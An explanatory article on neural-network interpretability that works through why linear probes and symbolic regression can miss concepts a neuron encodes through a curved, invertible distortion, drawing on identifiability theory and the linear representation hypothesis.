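# Why linear probes and symbolic regression fail on concepts that neural networks encode non-linearly

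## What it means for a hidden neuron to encode a concept

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network has learned in terms that people can understand. They often look for concepts, which are quantities a person could name or write down, such as the energy of a pendulum, the determinant of a matrix, or the sentiment of a film review. Networks often compute such quantities while solving another task, even though nobody programmed them to. To find a concept inside a network, researchers commonly use a linear probe, a simple regression from the network's internal values to the concept, or symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula. Either method can miss a concept that a neuron fully encodes, because the neuron may output a distorted version of it.

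### Neurons and the networks around them

A feedforward network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers a from the layer before it, multiplies that list by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b and applies a fixed non-linear function σ to every entry:

a′ = σ(W a + b)

Each entry of a′ is the output of one neuron. Common choices for σ are the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1, and ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the network's final output is close to the desired one. They then stay fixed, so the input x alone determines the value of every neuron in every layer, and any neuron can be treated as a function f(x). *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients* (Wetzel, 2024) takes this view, under which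 two networks that compute the same f with very different weights encode the same thing.

Hidden neurons are the neurons between a network's input and its final output, and their values for a given input are called activations. The activations of a hidden layer represent each input as a point in a latent space. A hidden layer with only one or a few neurons is a bottleneck, because everything the later layers use has to pass through it. An autoencoder has a bottleneck in the middle. Its encoder compresses the input into a few numbers, its decoder rebuilds the input from them, and training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt version. A classifier assigns inputs to categories. With two categories, its last neuron usually applies a sigmoid to a number f(x) so that the result can serve as a probability. The function of interest is f(x), before the sigmoid is applied.

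A Siamese network consists of copies of one network that share weights and process different inputs. Wetzel, Melko and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symmetry Invariants and Conserved Quantities by Interpreting Siamese Neural Networks*, gave each of two copies a single-neuron bottleneck with output f(x) and computed sigmoid(w (f(x) − f(x′))² + b) as the probability that the inputs x and x′ belong to different classes. For these predictions to be correct, f must take nearly the same value for all members of a class and different values for members of different classes. In a physical system, the natural candidates for f are quantities that stay constant within a class.

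For example, the input x can consist of the four entries A₁₁, A₁₂, A₂₁ and A₂₂ of a 2×2 matrix A. The trace, A₁₁ + A₂₂, and the determinant, A₁₁A₂₂ − A₁₂A₂₁, do not change under a similarity transformation, which replaces A by MAM⁻¹ for some invertible matrix M. In *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, Patel and Wetzel (2025) trained Siamese networks on triplets: a random matrix, a transformed copy of it, and an unrelated matrix. The loss is zero only if the first output is closer to the second than to the third by a fixed margin. The bottleneck neuron encoded the trace. When Patel and Wetzel gave all three matrices in each triplet the same trace, so that the trace could no longer distinguish them, the neuron encoded the determinant instead. The training data never contained either quantity as a label.

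### Encoding as reconstruction in both directions

What does "carrying the determinant" mean, if the neuron's output is not literally the determinant? Wetzel's answer has two halves. The neuron f contains the full information about a concept g if one can reconstruct g(x) from f(x). It contains nothing else if one can reconstruct f(x) from g(x). When both hold, there is an invertible function φ, the distortion, such that

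f(x) = φ(g(x)).

Suppose that a neuron outputs f = g + g³, where g is the determinant. (This φ is invented for easy arithmetic; real ones have no tidy formula.)

| Matrix, row by row | Trace | Determinant g | Output f = g + g³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), (3, 2) | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0), (5, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (3, 1), (1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| (2, 1), (1, 2) | 4 | 3 | 30 |

If we know φ, we can recover the determinant from an output of 10 by solving g + g³ = 10, which gives g = 2. The trace cannot be recovered from the output, because the first two matrices have different traces and the same output. These two matrices belong to the same level set, the set of all inputs for which a function takes the same value. An encoding has exactly the same level sets as its concept and differs only in the value it takes on each one.

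Under this definition, a neuron that outputs g² does not encode the determinant g if the data include both signs, because determinants of 5 and −5 give the same output. It does encode the determinant's absolute value. A neuron that outputs g + A₁₁ fails the other half of the definition, because the determinant alone is not enough to predict its output.

By this definition, if f encodes the determinant, it also encodes twice the determinant and e raised to the power of the determinant, because these are all invertible functions of one another. The reconstruction test gives no reason to treat "determinant" as a truer label than the others. The determinant stands out only because people find it short and familiar, so Wetzel looks for a readable member of the family of functions that hold the same information.

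In its exact form, this is an idealisation. Wetzel assumes that f and g have continuous derivatives and that the data fill a bounded region without holes, and he grants that images or categorical data may not satisfy this. Trained networks are also imprecise, so a plot of f against g shows points scattered around a curve. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, include this imprecision in their definition. They define a feature (their word for a concept) as a function of the input text that exists independently of any model, and a decoder recovers it if the error stays below some ε on every input in a chosen set. They require only that the feature can be reconstructed from the activations, not the reverse. That is sensible for a whole layer of a language model, which holds many features at once, because no single feature could be enough to rebuild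 the layer's activations. Requiring both directions is reasonable for a bottleneck of one neuron.

### Three things that all go by the name "non-linear"

The concept itself may be a non-linear function of the input. Doubling every entry of a 2×2 matrix doubles any weighted sum of the entries, such as the trace, but quadruples the determinant, so no weighted sum can reproduce the determinant. Another example is the spacetime interval from special relativity, −t² + x² + y² + z², which is the same for observers in relative motion. For this concept, Wetzel and colleagues fitted polynomials in the inputs to the output of their bottleneck neuron. A degree-one polynomial explained essentially none of the variance on test data (R² = 0.0005, where 1 is a perfect fit), while a degree-two polynomial explained almost all of it (R² = 0.989).

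The interval is a non-linear function of the inputs, but the neuron's output is close to a straight-line function of the interval. The degree-two fit was roughly 88 times the interval minus 60, and going to degree four raised R² only to 0.991. The paper describes the plot of one against the other as a non-linear correlation, but with so little variance left unexplained, φ can't have bent very much over most of the data.

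A non-linear distortion occurs when φ itself is curved. In the table above, the determinant rises in equal steps, 1, 2, 3, while the output goes 2, 10, 30. This can happen because the training objective usually does not fix the scale of a hidden neuron. The shape of φ is also independent of how complicated the concept is. A neuron that outputs 3g + 2, where g is the determinant, encodes a non-linear concept with a straight φ, while one that outputs the trace plus its cube encodes a linear concept with a curved φ. In practice, though, non-linear concepts and curved φ may well occur together. Patel and Wetzel plotted the bottleneck output against the true concept for their networks and found an almost straight line for the trace, which a single linear layer could compute, but curves for most of the other quantities. They give no numerical measure of the curvature, so their plots show that distortion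 occurs but not how large it usually is.

Finally, a concept may lie along a curve through several neurons. Suppose two neurons output the horizontal and vertical position of the tip of a clock's hour hand. They determine the hour together, but neither neuron does so alone, since the tip is at the same height at three and at nine, and neither does any weighted sum of the two. The equation f = φ(g) therefore doesn't apply, because no single neuron f encodes the hour. Researchers have reported such curved representations in language models, including for the days of the week.

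A linear probe on the bottleneck works from activations, so it has to deal only with φ. The network has already computed the determinant, however complicated that is as a function of the four matrix entries. Symbolic regression on the neuron's output starts from the matrix entries, so it has to deal with the determinant and φ at once.

### Probes test a candidate, symbolic regression looks for one

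To fit a linear probe, a researcher needs inputs for which the concept's value g(x) is already known, and the activations h(x) that the frozen network produces for them. Fitting finds the weights w and the constant b that bring w·h(x) + b as close as possible to g(x). The weights w give a direction in activation space, and the probe is scored on inputs held back from the fitting, using R² for a numerical concept and accuracy for a yes-or-no one. With a single neuron, fitting the probe means drawing the best straight line through a plot of g against f. A non-linear probe replaces the line with a more flexible function, typically a small neural network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, warns that a low score may mean either that the information is absent or that the probe was too simple to extract it, and that a high score doesn't show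 whether the rest of the network uses the information.

Symbolic regression takes a table of inputs x₁, …, xₙ and a target y, and returns a formula for y in terms of the inputs. When the aim is to interpret a neuron, y is the neuron's output. The user first picks the building blocks, say addition, multiplication, sine and exponential. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha et al., 2025) notes that the right choice depends on the problem, and that one should add Bessel functions for the vibrations of a spherical membrane. Many programs, including the widely used PySR, then run a genetic algorithm. They store each candidate formula as a tree of operations, make random changes to some trees, swap branches between others, keep the ones that fit best, and repeat this over many generations. They usually return a list, called the Pareto front, of the most accurate formula found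 at each level of complexity. The user chooses from it by judging how much extra accuracy justifies a longer formula.

A probe can only test for a concept that somebody has already thought of. If nobody had heard of determinants, there would be no determinant values to fit the probe to. Patel and Wetzel's main criticism of interpretability work in science is that most of it compares a latent space with concepts the researchers already know, so it cannot find new ones. Symbolic regression does not need a candidate concept, but it can only find formulas that use the chosen building blocks and are short enough for the search to reach. The polynomial fits to the spacetime neuron fall between the two, because they assume that a low-degree polynomial is enough without assuming a particular formula.

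### The linear representation hypothesis

Linear probes are popular partly because of the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that a concept corresponds to a direction v in a network's activation space. If this holds, the projection v·h(x) approximately measures how strongly the concept is present in input x, and adding a multiple of v to the activations shifts the network's behaviour accordingly. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

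The hypothesis has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, every feature that a network uses is a direction. Barez and colleagues write this as h(x) ≈ α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …, where h(x) is the network's activations and each coefficient α is the strength of one feature. In the weak form, some features are directions and others need not be. One good counterexample can refute the strong form, and curved representations, such as the one for weekdays, are candidates. The weak form is much harder to test, and Lee and colleagues doubt whether it should be called a hypothesis at all. They point out that a supporting result for one feature is little evidence about the next, that two studies of "gender" may measure different things, and that new models keep replacing the ones already examined.

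The projection v·h(x) onto a single direction v is a function of the input, like a neuron's output, so we can ask whether it equals φ(g(x)) for some concept g. Under the hypothesis, the projection measures the strength of the concept in the ordinary sense, which requires φ to be close to a straight line. If equally spaced determinants have projections of 2, 10 and 30, the direction encodes the determinant fully but meets the hypothesis only loosely, because the projections keep the determinants' order but not their spacing.

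A linear probe can also fail to read concepts that a layer stores as directions without any distortion. Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation (concepts are stored as directions) from linear accessibility (linear probes can read them), and prove that the first does not guarantee the second. When a layer holds more features than it has neurons, their directions overlap and interfere, so a linear probe for one feature also picks up a little of every other feature present in the input. If at most k features are active at a time, a suitable non-linear decoder can recover them all from a number of neurons roughly proportional to k, while linear probes need close to k².

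## Why training leaves the scale of a concept free

Training reduces a loss, which measures how far the network is from doing its task. The loss depends on a hidden neuron only through later steps, such as further layers or a comparison between two outputs. If those steps can compensate for a distortion φ, the loss is the same with or without it, and something other than the objective determines which φ the network learns. How much φ can vary depends on the objective.

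### The triplet loss sets a minimum gap

Patel and Wetzel call the three members of a triplet the anchor A, the positive P, which belongs to the same class as the anchor, and the negative N, which doesn't. The loss for one triplet is

max(d(f(A), f(P)) − d(f(A), f(N)) + α, 0)

where d is the squared distance between two outputs and the positive constant α is the margin. Without the margin, a network could reach zero loss by giving every input the same output.

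Suppose the concept g takes only the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, the neuron's output depends only on g, and α = 1. The anchor and the positive then have the same output, so the first distance is zero. The loss is zero for every triplet if the outputs for different values of g are at least 1 apart.

| Outputs for g = 0, 1, 2, 3 | Smallest squared gap | Largest loss for any triplet |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0 |
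| 0, 1, 4, 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

A neuron can encode a concept's values linearly, squared, or in shuffled order, and all three work equally well under the training loss. A linear encoding fails if its values are too close together. The loss therefore sets a minimum gap between classes but leaves the spacing open beyond that. It also doesn't determine which concept the neuron encodes, because the sum of a matrix's trace and determinant is as constant within a class as either of them alone.

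Most physical quantities vary continuously, which changes the picture in two ways. Shuffling is no longer possible, because a continuous, invertible φ on an interval must either rise throughout or fall throughout. Zero loss is no longer possible either. A random negative can have almost the same concept value as the anchor, in which case their outputs are almost the same too, and the loss for that triplet is close to α. The average loss is

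E[max(α − (φ(g) − φ(g′))², 0)]

where g and g′ are the concept values of the anchor and the negative. Multiplying φ by a larger and larger constant leaves fewer and fewer pairs within the margin, so the average loss falls towards zero whatever the shape of φ.

Real networks have finite weights, so their outputs have a limited range, and within that range the shape of φ affects the loss. If q is the density of the outputs and the margin is small compared with their range, the average loss is approximately (4/3) α^(3/2) ∫ q(u)² du. This integral is smallest when the outputs are spread evenly, which requires φ to be steep where concept values are common and flat where they are rare. For example, the distribution of the determinant of a 2×2 matrix with independent standard normal entries has a sharp peak at zero, so the best φ would be an S-shaped curve.

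Other influences on φ can outweigh the one in this calculation. If the matrix entries are random and independent, values of the trace also cluster in the middle of their range, so by this calculation the trace should have an S-shaped encoding too. But its encoding in Patel and Wetzel's networks was almost straight, presumably because a single linear layer can compute the trace.

### Autoencoders and classifiers

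In an autoencoder, the decoder can undo any invertible φ as long as it is flexible enough to compute φ⁻¹. Suppose every data point has the form (t, t²), with t between 0 and 1. One encoder outputs z = t, and its decoder returns (z, z²). Another encoder outputs z = eᵗ, and its decoder takes the logarithm first and returns (ln z, (ln z)²). Both reconstruct every point perfectly, so they have the same reconstruction loss. In general, if a decoder D works for the encoding g, then applying φ⁻¹ followed by D works for φ(g). The same argument applies to any hidden neuron that has enough non-linear layers after it.

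The labels of a binary classifier constrain the neuron before the final sigmoid even less. In one of Wetzel's data sets, the label of a point (x₁, x₂) depends on whether g = x₁² + 2x₂² exceeds 1. The functions g − 1 and g³ − 1 are both positive outside the ellipse g = 1 and negative inside it, so both classify every point correctly. The function (g − 1)(1 + x₁²) also classifies every point correctly, but it is not a function of g. The only level set it shares with g is the decision boundary. Correct labels therefore don't guarantee that f = φ(g) for some φ, although f was almost linear in g in the network Wetzel trained on this data set.

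Classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. This loss constrains more than the sign of f only if the labels are noisy. In that case, the best f(x) is the log-odds of the label, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that input x has label 1. Without noise, doubling an f that classifies every input correctly always lowers the loss, so f keeps growing until something else stops it.

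The type of noise then determines φ. Suppose the label is 1 whenever g plus a random error exceeds 1. The log-odds are exactly linear in g if the error is logistic. If the error is normal, they are nearly linear close to the boundary and grow roughly with the square of the distance farther out. With little noise, however, almost every point away from the boundary has the expected label, so a finite data set hardly constrains φ there.

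### What determines φ in practice

A neuron's activation function can make the encoding non-linear by itself. Even if a weighted sum z is a linear function of g, sigmoid(z) flattens out at both ends. This is one reason Wetzel removes the final sigmoid before interpreting a classifier. A ReLU on a bottleneck neuron is worse because it outputs zero for every negative z, which erases the differences between those inputs. Wetzel recommends ELU for hidden layers, mainly because it causes fewer numerical problems with gradients. ELU leaves positive values unchanged and turns a negative z into eᶻ − 1. It preserves the order of all values but squeezes the negative ones into the interval between −1 and 0.

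Regularisation also favours some distortions over others. Its most common form, weight decay, discourages large weights by penalising their squares. A very steep φ needs large weights in the layers before the neuron, and a very flat one needs large weights in the layers after it to magnify small differences. In the autoencoder example, an encoder that outputs t³ needs a decoder that computes a cube root, whose slope is infinite at zero. A finite network can only approximate this, so gentler encodings have an advantage. Wetzel's classifiers used a weight penalty, dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) and early stopping, all of which can affect how large and how curved f becomes.

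The range of the training data matters because any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough interval. The distortion g + g³ differs from g by 1% at g = 0.1, but at g = 3 its cubic term is nine times as large as its linear term. So the same network could appear to encode the concept linearly on one data set but not on another.

Narrowing the range would be a poor remedy, because it also makes different concepts hard to tell apart. Between −0.5 and 0.5, for example, the polynomial x − x³/6 is within 0.0003 of sin x. In some of their experiments, Patel and Wetzel found that the network had learned a polynomial approximation of the intended quantity, and they fixed this by sampling from a wider range. A wider range makes the concept easier to identify, but it also exposes more of the distortion.

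### What identifiability theory proves

Statisticians study this kind of freedom under the name identifiability. A model is identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of observations. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give an example of a non-identifiable model. A computer draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The probability of heads depends only on μ/σ, so μ and σ cannot be determined separately, however many results are observed.

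The closest theory for hidden neurons comes from independent component analysis (ICA), the problem of recovering independent hidden sources s from observed mixtures x. In linear ICA, x = As for some unknown invertible matrix A. If the sources aren't normally distributed, one can recover them up to their order, sign and scale. In non-linear ICA, x = m(s) for some unknown smooth and invertible function m, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence is not enough to recover the sources in this case.

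The proof rests on a construction that Darmois published in 1952. For two observed variables x₁ and x₂, it defines z as the probability that the second variable is smaller than x₂, given the value of x₁. Whatever x₁ is, z has a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, so z is independent of x₁. The pair (x₁, z) therefore qualifies as a pair of independent sources, even if x₁ is a mixture of the true ones. Starting from another combination of x₁ and x₂ gives another valid pair, so there are infinitely many solutions, and the data give no way to choose between them.

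In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a related result about disentanglement, which means training a network without labels to represent each underlying factor separately. For two or more independent factors, infinitely many invertible maps leave the joint distribution unchanged but make every new factor depend on every old one. For example, rotating two independent standard normal variables by 45 degrees does this. A method that has only the observations cannot tell the original factors from the rotated ones. The team also trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets, using six methods, and found that the random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

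Both results concern the mixing of several factors, so neither explains the distortion of a single neuron. For a single continuous factor with a known distribution, the only continuous invertible maps that preserve the distribution are the identity and one that reverses the order. Variational autoencoders add a penalty that pulls the latent values towards a chosen distribution, usually a standard normal one. If a single latent neuron encodes one concept and matches the chosen distribution exactly, φ is fixed up to its direction. With a normal target, φ turns the concept's own distribution into a normal one, so it is straight only if the concept is itself normally distributed.

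The freedom that corresponds to φ is the one that remains after a method has separated the sources correctly. Hyvärinen and colleagues call the rescaling of a source by a monotonic function "fundamentally unidentifiable" in non-linear ICA, just as the scale of a source is in linear ICA. Most researchers in the field aren't concerned by this. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) describes it as trivial compared with the mixing problem, which is fair if the goal is to separate the sources. But this rescaling is the main obstacle to reading a concept off a neuron with a linear probe or finding the concept's formula with symbolic regression.

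Several theorems recover more by assuming more. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, assume that we also observe an auxiliary variable u, such as a class label or a time index, and that the sources are independent once we know u. In a simple version of the argument, which Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch, the log-density of source i is bᵢ(sᵢ) + λᵢ(u) qᵢ(sᵢ), up to a constant. The functions bᵢ and qᵢ stay the same while λᵢ changes with u. The log-density of the observation x also contains a term for the mixing function m, but that term doesn't depend on u. Subtracting the log-density at some reference value u₀ removes it:

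log p(x|u) − log p(x|u₀) = Σᵢ (λᵢ(u) − λᵢ(u₀)) qᵢ(sᵢ) + constant

The left side depends only on the distribution of the data, so any two models that fit the data perfectly must agree on the right side. With enough different values of u, the resulting linear equations let us express each qᵢ(sᵢ) in one model as a linear combination of those in the other.

The theorem therefore solves the mixing problem but leaves each source distorted, because it recovers only qᵢ(sᵢ), up to a linear map. If only the variances of the sources change with u, for example, then qᵢ is the square, and even the sign of a source is lost. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, and *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that practitioners cannot use it to work out how many samples they need.

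*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves that a large family of discriminative models, which predict a label or target from an input, have representations that are identifiable up to a linear map. The reasoning is easiest to see in a classifier whose last hidden layer h(x) gives label y a probability proportional to exp(h(x)·u(y)), where u(y) is a vector of weights for that label. If a second network with layer h′ and weights u′ assigns exactly the same probabilities, then for any two labels y and y₀

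h(x)·(u(y) − u(y₀)) = h′(x)·(u′(y) − u′(y₀)).

With enough different labels, these equations determine h(x) as a linear function of h′(x).

The theorem only compares two networks with each other, not with a human concept. If the determinant lies along a curve in one network's last layer, it also lies along a curve in the other's. The theorem also doesn't cover hidden neurons followed by more non-linear layers, because those layers can undo a distortion, as in an autoencoder.

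Contrastive learning trains a network to give related inputs similar representations and unrelated inputs different ones, much as a Siamese network does. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021) proves that, under certain assumptions about how the data arise, minimising a common contrastive loss called InfoNCE recovers the true factors up to an orthogonal linear map, such as a rotation. With a single factor, φ would then be a straight line.

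The triplet loss gives no such guarantee for matrices and trajectories, because the members of a positive pair there have exactly the same concept value. Such pairs indicate whether two values are equal or different, but not how far apart they are. If the members of a positive pair differed slightly in the concept, and the typical size of that difference were the same everywhere, it would provide a unit of distance. The guarantee depends on assumptions of this kind about the data, so it is only reliable to the extent that the data satisfy them.

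### What pushes φ towards a straight line

A regression target fixes the scale of only the output neuron. If the target is g and the loss is the squared error, the best output is g itself, so φ is the identity. Wetzel gives the example of a network that learns a/(exp(b x₁ + c sin(d x₂)) + 1), which is a function of the simpler quantity x₁ + (c/b) sin(d x₂). A hidden neuron that encodes this simpler quantity may do so with any invertible φ that the later layers can correct.

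A linear readout extends the constraint to the layer before it. If the output is w·f(x) + b for a single bottleneck neuron f, and has to equal g(x), then f(x) = (g(x) − b)/w, so φ is a straight line. Graph networks that add up the messages between objects before processing them further impose a similar constraint on the messages. When the layer before the readout has many neurons, only one weighted sum of them has to equal g, and the rest of the layer can still encode g along a curve. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) found in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that combining weight decay with a linear readout straightens the rest as well.

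Straight encodings may also be less common than published results suggest. Patel and Wetzel suspect a publication bias, because the usual interpretation methods fail on curved encodings and researchers rarely publish failed interpretations.

Large language models have a linear readout as their last step. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, argue that this, together with gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, explains why concepts in these models often correspond to directions. They assume that hidden yes-or-no concepts, such as "royal" and "male", determine the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model turns a context x into a vector e(x), has a vector u(y) for every token y, and gives y a probability proportional to exp(e(x)·u(y)). It follows that

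log [p(king|x) / p(queen|x)] = e(x)·(u(king) − u(queen)).

Suppose that the context leaves the gender open and that gender is independent of all other concepts. The log-odds of male to female are then the same for "king" and "queen" as for "man" and "woman". So u(king) − u(queen) and u(man) − u(woman) have the same dot product with e(x) for every such context, and can differ only by a vector orthogonal to e(x) for all these contexts. This argument requires the model to have learned the correct log-odds. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) gives some reason to expect that, by showing that gradient descent on linear models with fixed context vectors selects a solution whose score differences match the log-odds of the tokens that can follow a context.

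Real concepts are rarely independent, so Jiang and colleagues add an argument about contexts that determine the next token's gender. After such a context, the token of the wrong gender should have probability zero, which would require an infinitely large dot product. Gradient descent therefore keeps lengthening the difference vectors, and their direction approaches the one that separates male from female contexts by the widest margin. Only one direction does this, so the difference vectors for all word pairs become parallel. The proof covers a simplified part of the training problem, in which each context specifies a single concept. It also assumes either that the context vectors stay fixed or that all the vectors start out perpendicular to one another and equal in length.

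In simulations with three to seven concepts, the difference vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 means exactly parallel. Another test used Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B and pairs of sentences that were translations of each other. The average difference between French and Spanish context vectors was closer to the token differences for related concepts than to those for unrelated ones, but the similarities were lower than in the simulations.

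This explains why a yes-or-no concept has the same direction in different contexts. It cannot explain why φ would be straight, because a concept with two values has only two points on its curve, and any two points lie on a line. In the equation above, the last layer encodes the log-odds between two tokens linearly, so it encodes the probability of one against the other, which is a sigmoid of the log-odds, non-linearly along the same direction. The argument does not require a graded quantity, such as a year, a temperature or a determinant, to be a linear function of any log-odds.

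Some linear structure may not depend on training. Kutluozen and colleagues use a classical result about random features, which says that a weighted sum of enough random non-linear functions of the input can approximate almost any smooth quantity. In their simulation, a linear readout recovered two hidden coordinates almost perfectly from untrained networks with about 100 hidden neurons, even though those coordinates lay on a curved surface in the network's feature space. A successful linear readout is therefore weaker evidence for a direction than the parallel difference vectors of Jiang and colleagues, which also require the concept to change the representation in the same way in every context.

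## How linear probes fail, and when they still work

A linear probe on a single neuron has only two parameters, a slope and an offset, so we can calculate exactly how much a distortion worsens its fit. A probe on more neurons has more parameters, and in a wide layer it can often read a concept that no single neuron encodes linearly.

### One neuron

The probe predicts the concept g by wf + b, where f = φ(g) is the neuron's output. Least squares picks the w and b that minimise the average squared error, E[(g − wf − b)²]. The derivative with respect to b is zero when b = E[g] − w E[f], so the line passes through the point where both quantities take their average values. With this b, the derivative with respect to w is zero when

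w = Cov(f, g) / Var(f)

where Var is the variance and Cov(f, g) = E[fg] − E[f]E[g] is the covariance. Inserting both values leaves an average squared error of Var(g) − Cov(f, g)²/Var(f). R² is one minus this error divided by Var(g):

R² = Cov(f, g)² / (Var(f) Var(g))

The right-hand side is the squared correlation between g and φ(g).

Suppose g is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The average of gⁿ is then 1/(n + 1) for even n and 0 for odd n. If a neuron outputs g³, its covariance with g is the average of g⁴, which is 1/5. The variances of g³ and g are 1/7 and 1/3, so R² = (1/25)/(1/21) = 0.84. The same calculation works for other distortions of g.

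| Output f | R² of the linear probe | Rank correlation with g |
|---|---|---|
| g + g³ | 0.97 | 1 |
| g³ | 0.84 | 1 |
| g⁵ | 0.67 | 1 |
| exp(3g) | 0.67 | 1 |
| g²¹ | 0.24 | 1 |
| g² | 0 | 0 |

All of these neurons except the last encode g fully. Even when the distortion is invertible, R² can be arbitrarily close to zero. For a neuron that outputs gᵖ, where p is odd, R² is 3(2p + 1)/(p + 2)², which shrinks towards zero as p grows. The neuron that outputs g² encodes only the absolute value of g, and a linear probe for that absolute value would reach an R² of 0.94.

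Rank correlation replaces each value with its position in the sorted list, then computes the ordinary correlation. An increasing φ doesn't change the order, so the rank correlation stays at 1, and a decreasing φ gives −1. A low R² with a rank correlation near 1 or −1 is a good sign of a monotone distortion. The check only works on one number at a time because the activations of several neurons have no single order, so a researcher has to choose a neuron or a direction in the layer first.

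R² alone cannot distinguish distortion from lost information. A neuron that outputs g plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 has the same R² as the g³ neuron, 0.84. The noise can't be removed afterwards, but g can be recovered exactly from the g³ neuron, where an output of 0.125 means that g is 0.5. In a plot, the g³ neuron's errors follow a smooth curve, while the noisy neuron's errors scatter. For the g³ neuron, the best line estimates g as 1.4 times the neuron's output, which gives 1.4 when g is 1 and 0.175 when g is 0.5.

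The score also depends on the distribution of g. If g has a normal distribution, the R² for g³ drops from 0.84 to 0.6, because a few large values of g dominate the fit. For g + g³, widening the range of g from [−1, 1] to [−3, 3] lowers R² from 0.97 to 0.88.

A linear probe can still detect that a neuron is related to a known concept when the encoding is curved, although Patel and Wetzel expect the usual methods to fail on such encodings. An R² of 0.84 or 0.97 is enough for detection, and their own plots show clear correlations for the curved encodings as well. The probe is worse at measuring the concept's value, since it returns 0.175 where the true value is 0.5.

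A linear probe can also favour the wrong candidate. Suppose a neuron outputs v², where v is the speed of a ball on a weak spring and is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A linear probe for the speed reaches an R² of 0.94. The ball's total energy, in suitable units, is v² + 0.1x², where x is its position. If x is independent of v and has the same distribution, a probe for the energy reaches 0.99. A researcher comparing the two scores would conclude that the neuron encodes energy, although its output doesn't depend on position. The rank correlation is 1 for the speed and slightly lower for the energy, so comparing rank correlations would correctly pick the speed here.

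### Yes-or-no concepts

Many probes are trained to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a film review is positive. If the answer depends on whether g exceeds some value c, an increasing distortion does no harm, because g is above c exactly when f is above φ(c). For the neuron that outputs g³, for example, g is above 0.5 exactly when f is above 0.125. Researchers often evaluate such probes by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. When the question is whether g is above 0.5, every neuron in the table except the last has an AUROC of 1.

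A probe on the same neuron can therefore do well on a yes-or-no version of a concept and badly on the graded version. We also learn very little about φ from the high score, because it only requires the two groups to fall on the correct sides of a cut-off.

Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, probed a network trained to recognise individual gorillas. They started from DINOv3, a vision model Meta pretrained on unlabelled images, and trained it further with a triplet loss, which gave it no information about sex or age. They averaged the activations at each layer into 768 numbers per image and fitted linear probes to them. On gorillas that neither the network nor the probe had seen, the best AUROC was 0.91 for sex and 0.89 for adulthood, which is a threshold on age.

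The probe was trained with only two labels for sex, but its average scores for individual gorillas were graded. Most silverbacks (mature males) were at one end and most adult females at the other, with maturing males in between. This fits a graded underlying quantity, something like visible maleness, but the study has no independent measure of it, so the spacing of the scores can't be checked.

The result contrasts with the single-neuron bottlenecks of Patel and Wetzel, which were also trained with a triplet loss. But sex was about equally easy to read from DINOv3 before the extra training, so the result doesn't show that a triplet loss favours linear encodings. Nolting and colleagues conclude from this that the network inherited the concept and that the extra training mainly changed the concept's direction in the later layers.

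Yes-or-no probes also suit small data sets. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) tested probes for social bias on six language models in 72 settings, with 300 examples per probe. One type of more flexible probe never beat the linear probe's AUROC by more than 0.005, and another did so in only four settings. The 300 examples were too few to exploit any curvature in these representations.

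None of this helps if the concept has more than one threshold. Whether g lies between −0.5 and 0.5 is also a yes-or-no question, but no single cut-off on f can separate the yes cases from the no cases, even if φ is a straight line. The same problem arises with combinations of two features. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) took two numbers a and b, each either 1 or −1, and spread them over 64 artificial neurons with a random linear map and a constant shift. The concept was whether a and b were equal. A linear probe had an accuracy of 0.501, which is chance level, while a probe that also used squares and products of activations was always right.

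Each of the 64 neurons is a linear function of the same two numbers, a and b, so any linear probe on them computes αa + βb + γ for some constants α, β and γ. The scores for the two cases where a and b are equal add up to 2γ, and so do the scores for the two cases where they differ. The probe therefore cannot score both equal cases above both unequal ones, and having 64 neurons instead of two doesn't help.

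### Several neurons with different distortions

Extra neurons do help when their distortions differ. Suppose one neuron outputs g³ and another g⁵, with g again spread evenly between −1 and 1. Separately, they predict g with an R² of 0.84 and 0.67. The best linear combination, 3.6g³ − 2.83g⁵, reaches 0.95, because the second term cancels part of the curvature of the first. Adding a third neuron that outputs g⁷ raises R² to 0.98, whereas adding a second copy of the g³ neuron would leave it at 0.95.

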